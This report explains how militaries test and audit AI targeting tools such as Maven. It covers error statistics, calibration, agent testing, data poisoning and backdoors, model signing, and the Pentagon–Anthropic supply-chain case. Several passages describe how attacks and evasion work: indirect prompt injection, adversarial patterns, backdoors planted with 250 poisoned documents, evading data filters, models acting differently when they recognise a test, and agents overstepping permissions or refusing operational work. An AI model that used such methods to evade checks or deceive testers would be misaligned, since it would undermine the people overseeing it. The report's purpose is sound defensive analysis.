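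The number of trials grows quickly when each combination of conditions needs its own bound. The launcher claim covers two terrains, two air conditions and three types of truck, or 12 combinations. At 149 clean trials each, the test needs 1,788 different trucks. Adding night flights and a second camera would make 48 combinations and require 7,152 trucks. If the tool were exactly at the 2% limit in all 48, two or three would probably pass by luck.

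Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to define the operational space, collect evidence, and develop a rationale for the system's performance across that whole space. The rationale can reduce the amount of filming needed. For example, testers might argue that tippers and flatbeds look so alike from above that results for one carry over to the other. This argument becomes part of the assurance case, and an auditor can challenge it.

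### Why most flags can be wrong

A low error rate on civilian trucks doesn't tell an operator how many of the tool's flags are right, because that also depends on how rare launchers are. Suppose 2% of the objects in the video are launchers, and the tool detects 90% of them and falsely flags 5% of everything else. Out of 1,000 objects, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
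| 20 launchers | 18 | 2 |
| 980 other objects | 49 | 931 |

The tool raises 67 flags, of which 18, or about 27%, are correct. In general, if b is the share of objects that are launchers, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate, the share of correct flags is db / (db + f(1 − b)). Reducing f to 2% raises this share to 48%. So if a tool only just meets both claims in the assurance case and does no worse on other objects than on trucks, slightly more than half of its flags would still be wrong.

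Suppliers can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct, without changing the tool, by putting more launchers in the test set. If launchers make up half of the set, 95% of the flags from the original tool (90% detection, 5% false flags) will be correct. An auditor should recalculate this share using the proportion of launchers that troops can expect to see.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. The tool in the table gets 949 of 1,000 objects right, but software that never flagged anything would get 980 right. The US Department of Defense's guidebook gives a similar example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. That model is almost perfectly accurate but useless, because it never warns of an attack.

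The acceptable error rate also depends on how many recommendations a tool makes. At 1,000 a day, a 1% error rate means ten errors a day, and even 0.1% means one a day. US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran with Maven's help. The error rate for those strikes is not public, but a 1% rate would have meant 130 wrong targets. To show with 95% confidence that a tool giving 1,000 recommendations a day makes fewer than one error a month, testers would need about 90,000 trials without an error.

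An army is unlikely to film 90,000 different trucks, but it can add independent checks, use the tool less, or keep collecting evidence once the tool is in service. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) proposes a structure for the last option, in which quantitative data from operation and test results together support the safety target.

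### Who sets the limits

The supplier shouldn't decide how many errors are acceptable, since a looser limit is cheaper to meet. The testers shouldn't decide alone either, because they aren't accountable for the strikes. Under Manual 5000.101, the required performance comes from the requirements process, and the guidebook has testers verify that the balance between kinds of error reflects what the warfighters need. Richard and colleagues note that the decision-maker on fielding the tool is typically an authority outside the test organisation, who also weighs military need, cost and schedule.

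The requirements should not rest on the warfighters' priorities alone. A launcher that the tool misses may kill the commander's own soldiers, but the people killed because of a false flag may be civilians, who have no part in writing the requirements. Military lawyers and specialists in civilian harm should therefore help set the limit on false flags, and a named official should sign it before any results come in.

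They could start from the number of errors they will accept. If they will accept at most one civilian truck a day wrongly marked on the operators' screens, and the drones film 500 such trucks a day, the limit is 0.2%. Showing that the system meets this limit takes 1,497 trials without an error. The 2% in the specification would have allowed ten errors a day.

Meeting the limit isn't enough if a cheap fix would reduce the errors further. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* therefore uses two separate arguments, one that the system meets its numerical target and one that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable".

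False positives (civilian trucks that the tool flags) and false negatives (launchers that it misses) need separate limits because developers can reduce one by accepting more of the other. If they lower the confidence score at which the tool draws a box, it will find more launchers but also flag more civilian trucks. A single combined score hides this trade-off. The common F1 score, for example, combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of launchers that the tool finds). A tool with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 0.72, and so does one with 60% precision and 90% recall. The first misses 40 of every 100 launchers, while 40 of every 100 flags from the second are wrong. The guidebook warns that some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable whatever the combined score.

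Averages over several classes of vehicle have a similar problem. Suppose a tool sorts vehicles into ten classes, nine military and one civilian, and testers show it 100 vehicles of each. It correctly labels 99 vehicles in each military class but only 70 civilian vehicles. Its average accuracy is 96.1%, although it labels 30 civilian vehicles as military. The guidebook describes two ways to average over classes: pool all the vehicles, or calculate a score for each class and give every class equal weight. The second method often exposes a bad result in a small class, but here the classes are the same size, so both methods give a recall of 96.1%, and the high scores in the nine military classes hide the low civilian score. The requirement should therefore set a separate limit for civilian vehicles, and probably another for water tankers, which look more like launchers than family cars do.

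## Testing for malfunction before a system is fielded

Testers usually start with the model alone, then test the whole system that contains it, and finish with troops using that system in realistic conditions. A model can process a thousand stored pictures in minutes, but flying a drone over a thousand real trucks takes far longer, so it makes sense to find the common faults on stored data and keep the expensive field trials for faults that only appear there.

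The test frameworks of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office cover four areas in a similar order: AI models, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing. The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing calls for involving testers from the start of development, because developers refine a model continuously and each refinement needs evaluation. It also notes that nobody can test everything, partly because a small change in the input can change the output.

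### The model alone

Testers first run the model on held-out data, examples that the developers kept out of training, and compare its boxes with the right answers. If they pick video frames at random, one frame of a truck may end up in the training data and the next in the test, which makes the test far too easy. Holding out whole sites avoids this. To test for distribution shift, they should also hold out a whole type of terrain.

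A model's performance can drop sharply in a new setting. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, describes models that had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Testing on held-out pictures from Afghanistan could not have revealed this drop. Text analysis has the same problem, and Probasco and colleagues warn against using a tool built to measure public mood in one dialect of Arabic to assess social movements across the Middle East.

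To find out which condition causes the errors, testers can change one thing at a time. Suppose they film 100 civilian trucks in clear air, then film the same trucks from the same height in blowing dust. The software that marks launchers wrongly marks one truck in clear air. In dust it marks that truck and 14 others, so 14 results got worse and none got better. If dust made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 14 being for the worse would be about 1 in 16,000. Testers can repeat this with a low sun, a higher flight path or a different paint. Using software to add artificial dust to clear pictures is cheaper, but somebody has to check the artificial dust against real dust.

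Tests at this stage are easy to repeat, and they show which vehicles and conditions the model has trouble with. They can't reveal faults in the camera, radio link or map software, or show how an operator will respond when the model draws a box around an object.

### When a 90% confidence score is right 90% of the time

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of all the boxes with a score of 90%, about 90% should be correct. To check this, testers group the boxes by score and count. Suppose the launcher marker draws 400 boxes:

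| Average score | Boxes | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 100 | 53 | 53% | 2 points |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of boxes, is 9.25 points. The tool is overconfident, so a commander whose staff act only on the top group would expect 10 wrong boxes out of 200 but get 30.

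A system's confidence can far exceed its accuracy. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting AI had a confidence of 90% but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, according to a general quoted in Military Times. A user who trusted that score would have expected 10 errors in every 100 such outputs and would have got about 75. The general blamed the training data.

A tool can be well calibrated without being useful. If 2% of objects are launchers, software that gives every object a 2% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish a launcher from a bus. Testers therefore have to report detection and false-flag rates as well as calibration.

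Calibration also depends on how common launchers are. Suppose half the objects in a test set are launchers, and boxes scored at 90% are right 90% of the time. In a region where only 2% of objects are launchers, boxes with the same score would be right only about 16% of the time, even if every vehicle looked just as it did in the test. Developers can often fix this by rescaling the scores, without retraining the model, but the fix only holds for the mix and the conditions they assumed. An auditor should ask for a calibration table for each important condition, with a realistic share of launchers.

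### The model inside the larger system

At the next stage, testers send scenes with known answers through the real camera, video compression, radio link and map display. They also run the original files through the model alone and compare the results. If the model finds 91 of 100 launchers in the original files but only 78 after the radio link, compression is a likely cause. Some faults don't affect the model's score. For example, the model may draw a box around the right vehicle, but the software that converts pixels to map coordinates may place that vehicle on the building next door.

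Testers should also deliberately degrade the inputs, with a dirty lens, missing frames, a false GPS position or a slow network. If the network is slow, a map may show a truck's position from 30 seconds ago as current. At 60 km/h the truck travels 500 metres in that time, so the error could send a weapon to the wrong street. The system can't prevent every delay, but it can display the age of the information, and testers can check that it does.

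Testers should increase the damage to the input data in steps until the system fails. A tool might find 90% of launchers when a tenth of the frames are missing, but only 40% when a fifth are missing. Testers who tried only the first level would not see how close the system was to failing.

These tests catch faults in the connections between parts, but the testers choose the scenes and nobody works under time pressure.

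### Trials with troops

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces a description of a trial from the summer of 2020. An AI program scanned satellite images and suggested a target to soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in North Carolina. The soldiers confirmed that the target was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The trial was good evidence that the process from image to launcher could work, but almost no evidence about error rates, because it involved only one old tank on a friendly base.

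Only users can tell testers whether a tool is worth having. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) retells an episode from Manson's book in which special forces in Somalia received Maven's first software, found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later got some value from it. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong. Testers could have predicted the errors from scores on stored images, but probably not that the troops would disconnect the software or that it would find someone the screeners had missed.

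Field trials are too small to catch rare failures. An exercise with 40 targets and no errors only rules out error rates above about 7%. The people playing the enemy may also follow a script, and soldiers who know that nobody will die may approve a target more readily. Measuring how often operators catch the machine's mistakes takes separate experiments.

### Where the 60% figure for Maven comes from

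Critics often say that Maven is only 60% accurate, a figure that comes from a Bloomberg feature of late February 2024. The feature reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60% and could drop to 30% on a snowy day.

The figure applies only to tanks and to models from early 2024 or earlier. Later accounts applied it more broadly. In 2026, Military Times reported it as Maven's overall accuracy at identifying objects, falling below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Airwars places the drop in desert terrain such as western Iraq. Maven may well perform badly in both snow and desert, but one percentage from a snowy day isn't enough evidence to show that.

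It is also unclear what "correctly identify" means in this figure. Maven may have found 60 of every 100 tanks, or 60 of every 100 objects it labelled as tanks may have been tanks. Under either reading, the figure is not enough to work out how many civilian lorries Maven would label as tanks. The figure applies to the recognition models, not the Maven Smart System that displays their output. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs its own part of Maven, which Breaking Defense (2025) describes as an imagery analysis tool.

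Little information has been made public since then. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but gives no accuracy figure. NGA's undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists objectives that Maven has helped military commands with, including improving its models "to meet or exceed human" performance. The page gives no number or test conditions, and its wording does not make clear whether the models have reached that level. NGA's director told The Cipher Brief that the best way to judge a year's progress was how quickly the models ran, and that delays had fallen by 80% in a year, but faster models may be no more accurate.

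NGA has also started to accredit imagery models, through a pilot scheme that began in August 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). MeriTalk reported that by the following spring the agency had accredited two models, one of them in its Maven programme, using formal criteria and a standard "model card" that documents each model. If the cards state the test scores and conditions, they would be more useful to an auditor than the accreditation itself. No accuracy figure for Maven newer than the 60% one seems to be public, and that figure is a poor guide to the system's current error rate, which could be higher or lower.

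### Testers who play the enemy

Natural conditions such as snow can make a model fail, but an enemy also has reason to make it fail deliberately. In red-teaming, testers act as the enemy and try to cause such failures.

The simplest tests use decoys and camouflage. Testers put out real launchers, launchers under netting, inflatable copies and ordinary trucks, and record how the tool labels each. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. A test with launchers parked in the open would give a much higher rate.

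A second group of tests alters the input, for example with a painted pattern that makes a model overlook a vehicle. These tests need a control, such as a plain sheet of the same size. If the pattern hides 30 of 50 launchers and the plain sheet hides 6, most of the effect comes from the pattern. If the plain sheet hides 28, the model has trouble with partly covered vehicles in general. Testers should also print the pattern and fly a camera over it, because a pattern that works in a digital file may fail once dust, distance and video compression degrade the image. The test report should state how much access the testers had to the model, since people with a copy of it can usually find better patterns than people who only see its output.

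Systems that read text need a third kind of test, for indirect prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document). Checking the file's format doesn't catch these instructions, because the document can be well formed. Testers can plant harmless instructions, such as one to leave a fictitious unit out of the summary, and count how often the system follows them. They should vary the instructions' wording and position, and check the log of actions as well as the final answer.

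A low attack success rate gives little protection if the enemy can try often. If each planted document works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 documents works. Red-teaming results show only what one team achieved with its time and skill, and can't prove that a system is secure. Red-teaming is also unlikely to find a backdoor unless somebody happens to try the trigger.

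### What language models change

A trained image model normally gives the same output for the same picture. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, even at settings that users expect to prevent this, as Richard and colleagues point out. A model that names the right enemy unit in eight runs out of ten will usually pass a test that asks each question once, but in service it will name the wrong unit in one briefing out of five. Testers therefore have to repeat each question many times and report how often the model answers correctly.

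Language models also invent facts. To measure this, testers can ask one set of 100 questions that the supplied documents answer and another 100 that they don't, such as what the strength is of a battalion that none of them mentions. The correct response to the second set is that the information is missing. Both sets are needed because a model that always declined to answer would score perfectly on the second. When the model cites a source, testers should also check that the passage supports the claim.

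An AI's proposed battle plan has no known correct answer to check it against, so testers might score it in a combat simulator. That would compare one unproven model with another, because few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated, according to research cited by Probasco and colleagues.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might refuse an improper order in an obviously artificial scenario and comply when the same order arrives in ordinary message traffic. This is a more serious problem than a small sample, because even a million clean runs in recognisable tests only show how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Testers can partly check for this by running the same case in an artificial version and in one built from real logs. A difference in behaviour is a warning, but the lack of one may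 only mean that the model recognised both versions as tests.

### Eight assumptions that fail for agents

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

Long chains of steps make that promise hard to keep. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The real figure, which only tests of full-length tasks can establish, may be higher because agents can correct some mistakes, or lower because an early mistake can cause later ones.

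Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents and asked what each takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them:

| Testers assume that | With an agent |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so that one sample can represent many cases | Two troop reassignments look alike, but one leaves the main attack without protection |
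| They can specify the inputs | The agent chooses its own sources during the task |
| The connected tools and databases are known before use | New tools and other agents can join after certification |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory can alter behaviour with no new version |
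| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Parts that work alone also work together | Agents exchange free text, and sound plans can conflict |
| An operator can supervise the system | Decisions may come too fast, and for reasons too hard to see |

In one of their scenarios, several of these fail together. An agent maintains the map shared by a group of warships. It draws on ship radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports, looks for gaps in the map, and decides which source to query next. When the watch changes, the incoming officer inherits the map.

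Suppose testers switch off one ship's radar to see how much worse the map gets. The agent then requests data from a patrol aircraft, and the map gets better. This result combines the effect of losing the radar with the effect of the agent's choice of a new source. The agent may use a submarine instead in the next run, so the testers need many runs, with a record of every source, to separate the two effects.

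Suppose the system passes its tests and goes to sea. On the first night, it infers from a contact's slow, winding course that the contact is a fishing boat, and stores that in its memory. By the third watch, the officer sees "fishing boat" on the map and can't tell whether anyone saw one. The system may also use the label to decide that the contact needs no further checks. It now behaves differently from the version that passed, but nothing triggers a new test because nobody has changed the software. Wiping its memory each night would restore the tested version, but would also defeat the purpose of giving the system a memory.

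Testers can look for part of this problem before the system sails by giving copies of the agent the same scene with different memories, including an empty one, and comparing what each does. The comparison shows how strongly memory affects the agent's choices, but not what the memory will contain after a month at sea.

A team of agents needs to be tested as a team. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a malicious user obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve military command, but it shows that models that pass safety tests individually can still produce unsafe output when used together.

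The paper's claims about how agents affect test methods come mostly from reasoning about the properties of both, with no trials of a military agent. It draws mainly on American, British and NATO documents, and classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Still, the ship example requires only memory and the ability to choose sources, which are standard features of commercial agents.

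### Claims that tests can still support

Richard and colleagues say that current methods cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command work." They set out ten narrower claims and think that tests could support several of them once the methods mature.

The first claim is that the agent works within a declared mission. Makers of driverless cars already specify the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle, and then sample test scenarios from that range. A navy could claim that its agent maps surface ships in a given sea, using six named sources, and has no power to give orders. Testing within a declared range works less well in war than on roads, because the enemy will try to create conditions outside it.

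Another claim is that testers should check how an agent reached its answer. An agent could deliver a correct fuel report after searching a database it had no permission to open, and testers who graded only the report would pass it. Reading every step is slow, so developers use other language models as judges, but these need testing too. In one study that the paper cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Such judges are useful for flagging cases for a person to review, but they are a poor basis for certification.

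The easiest claim to test is that the agent can't take certain actions without permission. A separate program checks each command before it takes effect and blocks forbidden ones, such as a message sent to a weapon without an officer's approval. Testers can attack that program with thousands of forbidden commands, much as they would test ordinary software. But it can only enforce rules that somebody can write down precisely, so it would stop an unauthorised launch order but not bad advice that an officer then approves.

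Finally, testers can claim that results vary between runs by no more than a stated amount. To support this, they repeat each task with the same model, tools and starting memory. An average success rate isn't enough. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails the tenth has a 90% success rate, and so does one that fails each of the ten tasks in one run out of ten. Commanders could avoid giving the first agent the tenth task, but the second might fail on any task.

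### The Pentagon's request for a common test harness

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for an evaluation harness, software that puts different models through the same tests and reports the results in the same format. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was a partner in the request. According to Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, the harness had to accept AI from any contractor and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. It also had to simulate failing networks in a repeatable way, run automated attacks, and give decision-makers results they could understand and act on. The unit wanted "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". Companies had until 24 March to respond.

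A harness like this would help the Pentagon meet its target of giving troops new commercial models within 30 days of release, because testers could start on the first day with existing tests. It would also let an auditor compare an old model with its replacement on identical cases. But shared tests lose their value if suppliers can practise on them, so some cases have to stay secret and testers have to replace others regularly. A common harness also won't include local conditions, so somebody still has to add the trucks, dust and radio links of the place where the troops are going. The announcement was only a request for proposals, so a supplier who cites it as evidence of testing should have to produce the results.

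## Checking data, suppliers and model files for tampering

A launcher marker with a backdoor can score well on every test in a harness. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish backdoors from cruder tampering that only makes a model worse, which ordinary performance tests catch fairly well. To find a backdoor, auditors can search the finished model or check how its builders made it. For the second, they follow the data and files from the first drone flight to the computer that runs the model, and ask at each step who could have changed something and what record would show the change.

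### From the drone's camera to the deployed file

Few developers train a model from nothing. Most start with a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained on a large general collection of data, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own task. For the launcher marker, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Who could interfere | Record that could show it |
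|---|---|---|
| Collecting video | Drone crews; an enemy who parks staged vehicles under the flight path | Flight logs that match each clip to a time and place |
| Labelling | A labeller or supervisor at the contractor | The name and time behind each label, and every later change |
| Outside pre-trained model | Its maker; anyone who can alter the download site | The maker's signature and version number, and a list of its training data if the maker releases one |
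| Fine-tuning | Engineers who can edit the data or the training code | The exact data and code behind each training run, and who started it |
| Storage | Administrators; an intruder with a stolen password | Access logs and the file's hash |
| Updates | The supplier; an intruder posing as the supplier | The signature, the approval and the test results for that exact file |
| Remote access | The supplier's support staff; anyone using their accounts | Connection logs that the army keeps itself |

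An inventory ties these records together by listing every dataset, outside model and piece of software that went into the tool, with its version, supplier and date. It is most useful when a problem with a component or supplier comes to light. If police arrest an employee of the labelling firm, for example, the army can look up which datasets the firm worked on and which models were trained on them. Without an inventory, the army could not tell which models to suspect.

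The inventory will usually be missing the outside model's training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, says that no single organisation can practically vet all the public datasets and third-party models it relies on. If the maker publishes a model but not its data, the army can only record where the file came from and exactly what arrived. Some model file formats can also contain code that runs when a computer opens the file, so the army should only accept formats that hold nothing but the model's numbers.

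### Finding 300 bad pictures among 100,000

Suppose 300 of the army's 100,000 training pictures are the mislabelled trucks with orange tarpaulins that the enemy agent at the labelling firm added.

The easiest check uses provenance records, which show where each picture came from and who has handled it since. If the flight logs account for only 99,700 pictures, somebody has to explain the other 300. The check only works if the agent can't add false entries to the logs. The army should therefore keep its own copy of the pictures and have the firm send back only labels. The agent then couldn't add pictures, but could still mislabel real ones.

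Random re-labelling can catch wrong labels. A second team, which works for a different employer and can't see the first labels, re-labels a random sample. A sample of 1,000 would contain three of the agent's pictures on average, and would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. But if honest labellers get 2% of pictures wrong, the sample would also contain about 20 innocent mistakes, and three more wouldn't stand out.

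Sampling each labeller's work separately helps. Suppose 50 people labelled 2,000 pictures each, and the second team re-labels 40 from each person. An honest labeller would have about one error in those 40, while the agent, with 300 bad labels among 2,000, would have six or seven. The auditor should then check whether the errors have something in common, because a careless labeller's mistakes are unlikely to all involve orange tarpaulins.

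Re-labelling can't catch poisoned pictures whose labels are correct. If the 300 pictures show real launchers under orange tarpaulins, both teams will agree on every label, but the model may still learn that an orange tarpaulin means a launcher.

A statistical search can sometimes find these too. Analysts run every picture through a model and record the model's internal response to each one as a list of numbers. Pictures the model processes in similar ways have similar lists. Most pictures of launchers should form one large group, because the model responds to the launchers' tubes and wheels. A small separate group may mean the model is responding to something else, such as the tarpaulin.

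If the search flags 90% of the poisoned pictures and 1% of the clean ones, people have to check 1,267 pictures (270 poisoned and 997 clean) instead of 100,000. This check is necessary because clean pictures of launchers in snow might also form a small group. An enemy who knows how the search works may be able to avoid it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which intelligence officers work out how a company filters its training data and then publish material that gets through the filters.

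### When 250 documents are enough

Language models learn from far more data than any collection of launcher pictures, much of it from public websites. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

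Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

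The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, that is one document in roughly 620,000. An auditor would have to read nearly 1.9 million random documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one, so the random checks that work for launcher pictures are impractical here. Getting 250 documents into the data may not be hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection through Wikipedia alone, about 1,700 times the share that was enough in the experiment.

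The fine-tuning results may matter more to armies, which are more likely to adapt a commercial model than to train their own. The backdoor in these tests made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of a simple behaviour, writing gibberish. The researchers did not test whether a more complex one, such as leaving a particular unit out of a briefing, would take more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the safety training that commercial models get later. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Models with 13 billion adjustable numbers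 are also small by commercial standards. The tests covered only language models, so the figure can't be applied to a tool that recognises launchers.

Some evidence of data poisoning comes from outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories in 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety limits. Their source is an account the hacker co-wrote, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. If the account is accurate, one person poisoned a major commercial model without access to the company that made it.

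Searching the training text for the bad behaviour may not be enough to detect tampering. Souly and colleagues cite another 2025 experiment in which a model learnt secret responses to particular prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in its training data.

### What a matching hash proves

A hash is a short code that a program computes from the contents of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character hash whatever the size of the file, and changing a single number in a model changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. So if testers record the hash of the model they tested, and a technician later gets the same hash from the model file on a drone, the drone has the same model.

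An intruder who can replace the model may also be able to replace the recorded hash. A digital signature makes the replacement detectable. The signer computes the signature from the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the altered file. The tool should check the signature every time it loads the model and should not run if the check fails.

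A hash or signature doesn't prove that the file was clean when somebody signed it. If the agent's 300 pictures entered the training set in March and the army signed the finished model in April, every copy of the model will have a backdoor even though its signature is valid.

A hash also covers only the file it was computed from. The launcher marker might draw a box only when its confidence is above 80%, and that threshold may be stored in a separate settings file. If someone lowered the threshold to 30%, false flags would fill the screen, but the model's hash would still match. The army should therefore also sign the settings, the list of labels and the image-processing software.

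With ordinary software, an auditor can sometimes go further by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. This is rarely possible with a trained model. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which causes tiny rounding differences, so two training runs usually produce different files even without tampering. The auditor can still compare how the retrained and supplied models behave, but if both learnt from the same poisoned pictures, both may have the backdoor.

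### Separating duties

Separation of duties means that nobody can carry a change from start to finish alone. The engineer who adds data doesn't approve it, the engineer who trains the model doesn't sign it, and signing requires two people with separate keys. An insider could still corrupt some labels, but once re-labelling exposed the errors, the insider would need an accomplice to approve the corrupted labels.

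The logs need protection from the administrators who run the computers. In one common design, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so someone outside that administrator's control should regularly save a copy of the latest hash.

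Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect insider threats. They also list AI agents that act against their developers' wishes as a separate threat. If developers let an agent edit training data, they should give it no more freedom than an employee would have.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A supplier is harder to check than a single insider, because it builds the model and may be the only party that knows what went into it. American courts considered this problem in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

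Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop either limit. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive systems.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons for the designation in a four-page memo, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael wrote that Claude was a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during an operation. He also accused the company of wanting an approval role in operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December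 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic argued that the designation was retaliation for its public criticism and that it couldn't reach its models once they were on military systems.

The main technical evidence was a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business. He stated that a deployed model doesn't change, and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. To change it, the company has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. Ramasamy works for one of the parties, so an auditor would also want the military's own connection logs. But the government offered no evidence against his account. By 24 March, Michael had stopped claiming that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation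 and was arguing only that it might supply a corrupted update.

The concern about updates is technically sound, since a backdoor in a new version could well get through the Pentagon's tests. But the same concern applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic.

### Two courts, two statutes

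On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the designation unlawful. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin read it as applying to covert acts, not to a company's open position on contract terms, and found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech.

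She also objected to who wrote the risk assessment. Pentagon rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

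Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, notes that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority found it sufficient for upholding the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

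On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Neither ruling is based on a finding that Anthropic secretly altered a model.

### Declared limits and covert tampering

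Whatever the law counts as manipulation, an auditor has to separate contract limits, trained refusals and covert tampering, because each needs a different check.

A contract limit is a user's promise not to use the software for something it would still do. The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare in the Pentagon's version of Claude were contract limits, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, according to the California court. An auditor can find such limits by reading the contract.

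A model may decline a task because it was trained to refuse such requests. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A refusal in the middle of a military operation could lead to deaths, even if the supplier never hid the model's tendency to refuse. Testers can check for refusals by giving the model a few hundred requests from the unit's real work and counting how many it declines.

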